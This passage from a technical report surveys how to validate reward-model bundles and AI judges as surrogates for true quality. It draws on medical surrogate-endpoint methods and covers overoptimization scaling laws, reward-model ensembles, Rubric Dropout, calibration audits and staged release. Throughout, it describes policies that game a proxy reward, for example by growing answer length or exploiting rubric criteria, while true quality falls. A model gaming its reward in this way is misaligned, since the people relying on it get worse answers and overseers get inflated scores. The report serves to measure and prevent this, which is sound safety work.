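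Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give a confident medical answer 8 out of 10. The answer's true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring it 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case by showing that adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To find a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the panel or an assumption about what the errors look like.

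### Choosing the best of many responses

Even a small error matters when a developer searches for high scores, because the search also favors responses whose errors are large and positive. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much this effect can inflate the score of the best of K responses.

Let z₁ to z_K be the panel's average errors on the K responses. Suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. For any positive λ,

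E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) × log(E[e^(λz₁)] + … + E[e^(λz_K)]) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K).

On average, the chosen response's score therefore exceeds its quality by at most this amount, plus any error that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The expected loss of quality compared with the best available response is at most twice this amount.

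Suppose each judge has an error variance of 1. The limit on the overstatement is then:

| Panel | v | Best of 4 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 judges, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 2.75 |
| 20 judges, ρ = 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 2.62 |
| 20 judges, ρ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Going from 4 responses to 256 doubles the limit on the average overstatement, while quadrupling the number of correlated judges reduces it by only about 5%. This is a worst-case limit, and in simulations with normally distributed errors the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it.

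Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every possible panel of the five reward models chose among them. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it also reduced the overstatement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average. The test was weak because it used 120 problems and the language model got only 3% of its answers right. In a separate experiment, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

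The theory does not cover full training. It assumes either a fixed source of responses or errors that remain equally well behaved after each search step, and training may break both assumptions.

### Why one noisy reference is not enough

To measure shared error, a developer can subtract a reference rating from each judge's score and calculate the correlation between the remainders. But the reference rating is also noisy, and subtracting it adds the same noise to every remainder. Suppose five judges have independent errors with variance 1, and a physician's rating has noise with variance 0.5. Each remainder then has variance 1.5, of which 0.5 is common to all five. The judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, which gives an effective number of 2.1 judges when the true effective number is five.

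A second reference with its own independent noise solves this. If R is the panel's average score and q₁ and q₂ are the two ratings of the same response, the estimate is

Var(average error) = Cov(R − q₁, R − q₂).

The noise in q₁ is unrelated to the noise in q₂, so neither contributes to the covariance. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with a single reference with noise variance 1 and 0.623 with two references. For selection among responses, the developer should first subtract each prompt's averages, because an error equal for all responses to a prompt does not change which one is selected.

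The references must be independent of the judges as well as each other. If both physicians and all the judges overrate confident prose by the same amount, that error cancels in both differences and doesn't appear in the estimate. Two language models are therefore a poor pair of references. A physician's rating and a check of the patient's later outcome would be better, if both measure the same kind of quality on the same scale.

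So far, the two-reference method has worked only on simulated data. When Afrin and Shihab tried it on real math problems, 80 prompts produced a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs of responses. Two reward models they compared as possible references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models tended to disagree about which open-ended responses were better.

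### Overoptimization

When errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a higher score still predicts an improvement, but a smaller one, as in the earlier regression example. Overoptimization is worse because further gains in the score come with losses on the true outcome.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this systematically. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against each small model, and checked the result with the large one.

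They measured the strength of optimization by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is to write a response than the starting policy was. For best-of-K selection, they calculated it as log K − (K − 1)/K. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain according to the large model closely followed

gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-K selection

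gain = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. Under best-of-K selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it reaches 1.0 at d = 2, which corresponds to the best of about 148 responses. Choosing the best of 22,000 would reduce the gain to 0.75, although the small model's score would keep rising. The researchers settled on the best-of-K formula using data up to K = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to K = 60,000.

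Purely random errors like those above cannot produce this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the shift, described at the start of the report, toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long answers.

Larger reward models and more training labels gave higher peaks. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-K selection for a similar effect, so knowing a safe distance for one method helps little in choosing one for the other. The main weakness is that the reference was a large reward model standing in for human raters, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters approve and what people need.

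*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline under stronger optimization and may have made it worse.

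*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This suggests that the largest possible gain grows as √(log M). In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a √(log M) curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak. A curve in log M fitted almost as well.

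If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. The experiments involved choosing or reweighting existing responses, not training a policy, so the figure could differ in real training.

### Combining reward models to prevent it

In 2023, two groups tested whether using several reward models could prevent overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a small reward model that differed only in their random seeds. They used a larger reward model as the reference and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They compared the plain average of the five scores with two more cautious rules: the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

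Choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses caused no decline with either cautious rule, but it did cause one with the plain average when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

Using the lowest score protects the policy unless all five reward models overrate the same response. This experiment gave the models few shared biases to learn, because the added label errors were random and the other labels came from the reference itself.

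Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models made from different language models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models made from the same language model tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

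Ensembles of reward models with different starting models worked better than ensembles with the same one, and both beat a single reward model. Some faults survived in every case. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for summary quality made them too wordy, and training for helpfulness led to formulaic answers. According to the mathematical analysis in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), such faults survive because a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for its members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

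Later results suggest that the 2023 remedies are more limited than they first seemed. Kohli's judges came from different companies but were still equivalent to only about two independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's test, neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement was clearly better than the plain average, though choosing among 32 responses is much weaker optimization than choosing among 12,500. Cautious rules are still worth trying because they need almost no extra computation once the scores exist.

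### When components have different turning points

Each component of a combined reward can stop being useful at a different point in training. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) studied two components for a policy that continues everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either component alone first improved a separate evaluation score and then lowered it.

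When the researchers considered both components together, the best combination had different values from the two separate turning points. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose signals a and b both reward extra detail, and the true gain is

(a + b) − (a + b)²/8.

The more two signals have in common, the less reliable their separate limits are. With b at zero, the gain peaks at 2 when a = 4, and the same holds for b when a is zero. If a developer lets both rise to 4, the gain is 8 − 64/8 = 0. The gain is highest when a and b total 4, for example at 2 each.

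Moskovitz and colleagues then used the joint turning points as targets. Their method raises a component's weight during training while the component is below its target, and some versions lower the weight after the component passes the target. The evidence is preliminary because the policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the evaluation score averaged automatic measures of wording and variety. The joint optimum was also an estimate from a surface fitted to runs that each trained on one component, and none of those runs reached it.

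### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for this problem with rubrics. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. As in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the two scores eventually diverged. On medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

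Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, using the same remaining criteria for every answer to a given prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The largest model's average scores from the stronger judge were:

| | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
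| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 22 points without it. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have given a better policy than the average late checkpoint with dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

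Those gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. The one setting with repeated runs is the medium-sized model on medical questions. There, ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. Dropping similar criteria together scored 25.1% and 25.9%. Differences this large between runs could account for many of the reported improvements, though probably not for the 7-point gain in science.

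The stronger judge is also a model, so it may be biased too. A constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down without creating a peak, but a growing bias against the policy's new style could create one. Only people can determine whether the answers became worse.

### Finding the range in which a bundle works

None of these remedies makes a bundle safe at every strength of optimization, so researchers should state the range their validation covers, as the seventh policy in the earlier regression showed. For example, they could report that a bundle predicts physicians' ratings for gains of up to 0.4 points on its score when a given starting policy is trained with a given method.

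To find the range, the developer can measure the true outcome for policies trained on the bundle for increasing lengths of time, like those in the earlier set of 20. The lengths should be widely spaced, for example by doubling the number of training steps each time. In best-of-K selection, the developer can quadruple K instead.

In this made-up example, physicians rate the medical assistant's answers to the same 600 prompts at five points in training. All changes are relative to the starting policy. The 95% margins of error are about 0.08 for the rating and 2 percentage points for unsafe answers, and they are somewhat wider in the last row.

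| Training steps | Gain in bundle score | Change in physicians' rating | Change in unsafe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.3 |
| 200 | 0.4 | +0.18 | −0.5 |
| 400 | 0.6 | +0.22 | +0.2 |
| 800 | 0.8 | +0.15 | +1.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | −0.12 | +4.0 |

Step 200 is the better choice because the policy from step 400, although rated highest, is not clearly better and may already give more unsafe answers. More generally, a developer can choose the least optimized policy that is about as good as the best one, and stop even earlier if a serious harm starts to increase.

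The drop in the rating between steps 400 and 800 is within the margin of error, so without the policy from step 1,600, the developer could not be confident that the rating had started to fall. Finding where the decline starts usually requires training a policy past that point once, even though nobody will release that policy.

Picking the policy with the highest of five noisy ratings also overstates how good that policy is. If all five policies were equally good and the errors in their ratings were independent, the winner would look about 0.05 points better than it was. The developer should therefore measure the chosen policy again on new prompts.

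It would take one physician 600 hours to rate the answers from all five policies and the starting policy, at ten minutes per answer. Between physician ratings, a strong AI judge that is not part of the bundle can score the policies, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments. A fall in the judge's score is a good reason to stop and ask physicians. A steady score is weaker evidence, since the judge may share the bundle's errors.

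If the policy at the safe limit is not good enough, fresh human labels on its own responses may extend the range. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer divided the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model before each one. If α and β stayed the same throughout, the gain would increase by

βd × log k.

Four rounds would therefore add 1.39βd. This prediction was not tested, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. New labels also do little to correct errors that human raters share with the bundle, such as approving a confident answer that the raters have no time to check.

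## Calibrating the bundle and auditing it on each new policy

Tests on policies trained for increasing lengths of time show how far a developer can optimize a policy against a bundle, but only for one starting policy and one training method. If the next policy comes from a different base model or training method, the developer has to decide whether the old evidence still applies. Drug researchers face the same decision with each new class of drugs.

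### A surrogate that holds for some drugs and not others

Progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer, probably in part because treatment after progression improved and newer trials tested different kinds of drug. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) sorted 35 trials by drug class and estimated the link between effects on progression-free and overall survival in each class. The last column applies the slopes to a drug that halves the hazard of progression or death, ignoring the small intercepts.

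| Drug class | Trials | Slope (95% interval) | Predicted change in hazard of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 20% lower |
| Drugs that block a tumor's blood supply | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 28% lower |
| Anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 8% lower |

For the anti-EGFR drugs, the interval for the slope runs from a 51% fall in the hazard of death to a 46% rise. Nobody could yet rely on the surrogate for these drugs, however well it had worked for chemotherapy, though the nine trials don't show that it fails.

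Papanikos and colleagues also tried a model in which each class borrows information from the others. This narrowed the anti-EGFR interval to between −0.16 and 0.64, which still includes zero. But when one class differed from the others in simulations, full borrowing pulled its estimate toward theirs. A version that estimated from the data how much to borrow did better.

Taylor and colleagues note that lower LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular death in trials of statins but appears to predict it less well in trials of fibrates, another class of cholesterol drugs. In the framework they describe, evidence from a different drug class may not count as the highest level of evidence.

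In AI, the closest equivalent to a drug class is probably the method used to change a policy. Editing the system prompt, using a larger base model and running reinforcement learning on the bundle can all raise the same score by the same amount while changing the answers in different ways. A developer with twenty comparisons of edited prompts therefore has little evidence about the first policy trained by reinforcement learning. Waiting for twenty such policies is rarely practical, so the developer needs a check that works on a single new policy.

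### Turning scores into predicted outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan designed causal judge evaluation for this purpose. The developer first fits a calibration, a rule that converts scores into predicted labels, to a small random sample of responses with expensive labels.

In a made-up example, physicians rate 200 answers from the current medical assistant on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sorts the answers by bundle score into five bands of 40.

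| Bundle score | Mean rating, old policy | Calibrated prediction | Share of new policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 20–40 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 15% |
| 40–60 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 20% |
| 60–80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 35% |
| 80–100 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25% |

The ratings dip slightly in the third band, probably by chance. Isotonic regression, which Landesberg and Narayan use, finds the closest fit that never falls as the score rises. Here it replaces 0.50 and 0.45 with their average. The average prediction over the labeled answers still matches the average rating of 0.56. In practice the method works on individual scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose bands.

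The new policy's answers have higher scores, and their average prediction is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.475 + 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.64,

a predicted gain of 0.08.

A rule based on the score alone gives a long answer and a short one the same prediction if their scores match, even though many judges overrate long answers. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend first using a flexible regression to combine the score and the response's length into one index, then using isotonic regression to convert the index's ranks into predictions. The first stage can be any regression, so it could take every signal in a bundle, but their experiments used only one judge.

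The full estimate for a policy adds a correction term:

estimate = average of f(S, X) over all n responses + average of [Y − f₋(S, X)] over the m labeled responses.

S stands for the scores, X for other information such as length, Y for the label and f for the calibration rule. The minus sign in f₋ means that the prediction for each labeled response comes from a version of the rule fitted without that response, because including it would make the rule look more accurate than it is. The correction removes the average error of the predictions only for the population that supplied the labels, so labels from the old policy cannot correct an error that appears only in the new one.

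### The audit

The audit tests whether, among the new policy's responses,

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

The calibration transports to the new policy if the average prediction equals the average outcome under that policy. This condition is weaker than Prentice's fourth criterion because individual predictions may be wrong as long as the errors average to zero.

Suppose physicians rate 196 randomly chosen answers from the new medical policy, and their ratings average 0.06 below the predictions. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25/√196 = 0.018, and the 95% interval runs from −0.095 to −0.025. The interval excludes zero, so the calibration fails the audit. Subtracting 0.06 from the average prediction gives an average outcome of 0.58, which reduces the predicted gain from 0.08 to 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero.

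The developer could report the corrected 0.58, since the labels came from the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan advise against this by default. They prefer to refit the calibration with labels from that policy or to make no claim about the policy's level. The correction fixes only the mean, and a failed audit suggests that something about the answers has changed. Reading the answers with the largest errors may show what changed and whether the bundle needs another signal.

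Inaccurate predictions can pass the audit when their errors cancel out. If the predictions are 0.10 too low on the 80% of questions that are routine and 0.40 too high on the 20% about drug doses, the mean error is 0.80 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0. Splitting the same 196 labels by question type would reveal this, because the mean error on the roughly 39 dose questions would be about ten standard errors from zero. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking ten bands of the score separately, but with about 20 labels in each band, this check will usually miss an error smaller than about 0.16.

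Scores outside the labeled range are another problem, especially after training. Isotonic regression predicts the same value for every score above the highest labeled one. If the old policy never scored above 80, the calibration is not useful for evaluating a new policy that often scores 95. Landesberg and Narayan flag a policy when more than 5% of its scores fall outside the range.

### How well it worked on chatbot answers

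Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered each prompt: a version of Llama, the same model with a different random seed, a larger Llama, the first model with a different system prompt, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels used to calibrate it, at about 16 times the price.

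With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly. Its average across all sample sizes and label shares was 94%. The uncalibrated scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and calibrating on the score alone raised this only to 92%, so most of the improvement in ranking came from adding response length.

The 99% figure is less general than it appears. At the largest sample size, all 50 repetitions used essentially the same prompts and responses, and differed mainly in which ones had labels. Four of the ten pairs also included the unhelpful policy, which was easy to rank last.

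Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimated quality of each policy. The 95% confidence intervals computed from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The judge's scale differs from GPT-5's, so collecting more scores only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Calibrated estimates had about 70% less error.

Calibrated intervals can also be too narrow if they don't account for error in the fitted rule. Such intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted the rule each time, which brought coverage close to 95%. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

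The audit flagged that policy, whose answers were on average 0.31 worse than predicted on the 0-to-1 scale, while the other three new policies passed. This was an easy test because, with a standard deviation of 0.25, about five labels would usually be enough to detect a shift that large. In a second experiment, closer to what a developer might face, GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to programming problems, and the results were 0.065 worse than predicted.

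The main benchmark used GPT-5 in place of human raters throughout, so the results don't show how well either model would predict human ratings. The judge and the reference also came from the same company, so they may share errors.

The savings would probably be larger with human raters, who cost far more than GPT-5. Labeling 5% of one policy's answers and auditing the other four policies with 200 labels each would take about 1,050 labels, compared with about 24,800 for labeling all five in full.

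Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new responses by giving more weight to logged responses that the new policy would have been likely to write. This method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. For the policies that really differed from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the new policy would typically write. Running the new policy takes little compute, so developers have little reason to use this method for long answers.

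### Two ways to correct a judge

When labels are yes or no, developers can choose between two older kinds of correction, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

Misclassification correction starts from the judge's error rates. If a judge passes a share q₁ of acceptable answers and rejects a share q₀ of unacceptable ones, and passes a share p of all answers, the true share of acceptable answers is

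(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed people's on a labeled sample, so it doesn't need the error rates.

For example, a judge passes 65% of 2,000 answers. Physicians check a random 200 and accept half of them. The judge passed 90% of the acceptable answers and 40% of the unacceptable ones. Misclassification correction gives (0.65 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. The two methods agree here, but their precision differs:

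| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' 200 labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Misclassification correction | 50% | ±12.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 50% | ±6.0 points |

Misclassification correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge, because dividing by 0.5 doubles every error in the numerator. The basic form of prediction-powered inference is no better than ignoring the judge, because it gives a mediocre judge's verdicts full weight before correcting them. The tuned version weights the verdicts by how well the judge agrees with people, but even then this judge improves the estimate only about as much as 66 extra physician labels would.

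Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than misclassification correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method is more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. For graded scores, a calibration that follows the true curve can be more precise than the tuned version. The correction term in causal judge evaluation is based on the same theory.

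They also tried the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and labels for a random 10%. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for misclassification correction. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labeled votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using the judges seems to have saved no labels. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with q₀ + q₁ between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

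Misclassification correction has one advantage over calibration, which is that it can stay accurate when the share of good answers changes. Landesberg and Narayan fitted both methods to sets of votes in which one side won 30% or 70% of the time, then applied them to votes in which it won about half. Their own calibration was off by 0.14 in each direction, while misclassification correction stayed within 0.01. A judge's error rates can stay the same when good answers become more common, even though the meaning of a given score changes. Misclassification correction loses this advantage if the new policy's style changes the error rates too.

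Chen and colleagues assume that the labeled responses are a random sample of the ones under evaluation, and leave shifts between policies to future work. An audit meets this assumption if it labels a random sample of the new policy's own responses rather than reusing labels from an earlier policy.

### Headlines with real clicks

Persson and colleagues report a study in which the true outcome came from people. The news site Upworthy had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. In 417 of these headline tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged the ten predictions and calibrated them on other headline tests.

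| Source | Effect of a question on click rate (percentage points) | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the effect. Linear calibration also failed, leaving a gap to the human effect of 2.3 standard errors. The two flexible methods, which can fit curves and combinations of inputs, left gaps of 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors, small enough to be due to chance. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap, but the uncertainty is wide, and the random forest's gap could be anything from zero to more than 80% of the effect. The gradient-boosted estimate was also closer to the human effect with five predictions per headline than with ten, which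 suggests that some of the apparent success was luck.

The researchers ran an audit much like the one above, fitting the calibration on earlier tests and checking its average error on later ones. The linear version was off by 3.8 standard errors and the flexible versions by 1.6 and 1.4. The linear version therefore failed the audit, and it also got the effect wrong. A calibration can fail the audit and still get the effect right, because an error that is equal for both headlines shifts the average without changing the difference between them.

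Upworthy was also a favorable case because, according to Spotify, the treatments were short texts of one kind, thousands of past experiments were available, and models' training data includes a great deal about what makes headlines engaging. A new layout or pricing scheme would be a harder case. Developers can use past data to find out that a calibration fails on familiar changes, but not to confirm that it works for a kind of change nobody has tried, which is where they would most like to avoid a slow experiment. Spotify adds that a calibration fitted today may not hold in six months, because providers update and replace their models.

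### How many labels an audit needs

The number depends on how much the prediction errors vary and how small a shift the developer needs to catch. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / shift)².

With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a shift of 0.05, this gives (2.80 × 5)² = 196 labeled responses. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on every response, the labeling takes about 65 hours in total, a tenth of the time for the full comparison of 1,000 prompts described earlier. Detecting a shift of 0.10 takes 49 labels, and detecting 0.025 takes 784. The 50 to 200 labels per policy that Landesberg and Narayan recommend are therefore enough to detect shifts of 0.10 to 0.05, respectively, if errors vary this much.

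The size of the shift an audit should be able to detect depends on the decision. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026), a task force report from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, lists threshold analysis among the ways to explore uncertainty in a surrogate. In its simplest form, this means calculating how wrong the surrogate relationship would have to be to change the decision. In the medical example, a shift of −0.08 would cancel the predicted gain, so an audit that reliably detects a shift of 0.05 is useful. If the predicted gain were 0.02, the same audit could miss an error more than twice as large as the gain.

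To claim that any shift is small, the developer should again require the whole 95% interval to lie within a limit, here ±0.05. With 196 labels, a perfectly calibrated bundle would pass this stricter test only about 60% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% takes about 263 labels.

Repeated attempts also weaken an audit. A policy with a shift of 0.05 has a 20% chance of passing the ordinary test with 196 labels. If a developer makes small changes that leave the shift in place and audits each version on new prompts, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The developer should record every audit, including failures, and use a stricter test or more labels when there are many candidates. Checking four policies at once with the same overall risk of a false alarm takes about 279 labels per policy.

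An audit of average quality provides little information about rare harm. Even if none of the 196 answers is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 1.5%, so high-risk prompts need their own sample and limit.

Persson and colleagues describe the size of a human pilot as a tradeoff between two costs:

total cost = n × c + N × ℓ × P(n).

The pilot includes n people, each at a cost of c. N is the number of users who would receive the change, and ℓ is the loss per user from a wrong decision. P(n) is the chance that the estimate is wrong by enough to matter, which falls as the pilot grows. A change to the tone of a greeting may need no pilot. For a medical assistant with a million users, even a small reduction in P(n) can justify the cost of hundreds of labels.

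### What each level of evidence permits

Health technology assessment agencies, which advise on whether a health system should pay for a treatment, sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels. Level 3, the weakest, is a plausible biological reason, level 2 is individual-level agreement, and level 1 is trial-level agreement. ISPOR's task force uses the same levels and prefers the fuller statistical models described earlier, which allow for error in both effects.

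Practice is much looser. ISPOR reports that surrogates supported roughly three in five new US drug approvals in the past two decades, and that most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict a benefit to patients. Few submissions to assessment agencies included a rigorous validation, even though suitable methods exist. The trials needed to apply those methods are often missing, particularly for rare diseases.

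Regulators also accept different surrogates for different purposes. Taylor and colleagues give an example from IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. A fall in urinary albumin, a protein, can support conditional approval, and the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity then serves as the confirmatory measure. Urinary albumin also helps researchers choose doses in early trials, where a mistake has less serious consequences.

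The following table proposes a way to adapt these grades to a bundle of reward signals. Its limits should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Use of the bundle | Evidence needed first | Nearest use in medicine | Stop this use if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a live product | A plausible link to the outcome, and agreement with people on a random sample of responses (levels 3 and 2) | A marker in early research | Raters find problems that the bundle repeatedly misses |
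| Ranking candidate policies | Policy-level agreement for similar changes (level 1), or a passed audit for each finalist | A surrogate for choosing which drugs to test further | Human comparisons contradict the ranking more often than its stated error allows |
| Training | Policy-level agreement for policies trained on this bundle by this method, with a tested limit on the score gain | A surrogate validated for one drug class | Scores pass the tested limit, an audit fails, or a serious harm increases |
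| Release | A passed audit of the exact policy, human checks on high-risk prompts, and a randomized user test ready to start | Accelerated approval | The user test finds harm, finds no benefit, or misses its deadline |

Monitoring needs the least evidence because an alarm only prompts someone to look. Training needs more evidence than ranking because it produces new kinds of answers, shaped by whatever the score rewards. A bundle that agrees well with human judgment on individual responses but has no policy-level evidence can still be useful for monitoring. A developer who wants to train on it anyway should treat the training run as an experiment and collect human ratings at several checkpoints.

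#### The confirmatory test

For the medical assistant, the counterpart of a confirmatory trial is the later check in the earlier specification, which randomly assigns 2,000 users to one of two policies and collects their reports after four weeks. If the share of users whose problem improved is near 60%, this sample is large enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points between the policies. It is too small for rare harms, since reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of users who delay care they need would take about 2,300 users per policy.

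The developer should keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old policy until the test ends. If everyone gets the new policy on the first day, there is no comparison group. Obeticholic acid's confirmatory trial had a similar problem because some placebo patients switched to the drug once it was on sale. Users in the comparison group should still get urgent safety fixes, and the test should stop early if either policy is clearly causing harm.

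A release based on the bundle should also have an end date, such as eight weeks after launch. If the test has not produced a result by then, the developer restores the old policy unless they can give a specific reason for an extension and set a new date. Without an end date, a provisional release can become permanent just because nobody finishes the test.

#### Withdrawing the policy or the bundle

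A developer may have to withdraw the new policy, stop using the bundle for a particular purpose, or both. If users of the new policy come to more harm, the developer should restore the old policy at once, even if every score still looks good. This requires keeping the old policy ready to run, as OpenAI did when it reversed the GPT-4o update within days. If the bundle fails the audit but human ratings show that the new policy is better, the developer can keep the policy but should stop using the bundle to rank or train similar policies.

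Some changes should suspend the calibration before anyone has seen a bad result:

- The provider updates the model behind an AI judge, or the developer edits a rubric or changes the weights.
- The product reaches new users, languages or subjects.
- The training method or base model changes.
- More than 5% of scores fall outside the labeled range.
- The last audit is older than a limit set in advance, such as three months.

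The bundle can return to its previous use if a new audit shows that the old calibration still works. If the calibration fails, refitting it requires more labels, and the refitted calibration needs a fresh sample for its own audit. The developer should also add the results of confirmatory tests to its set of policy comparisons, whether or not they favored the bundle.
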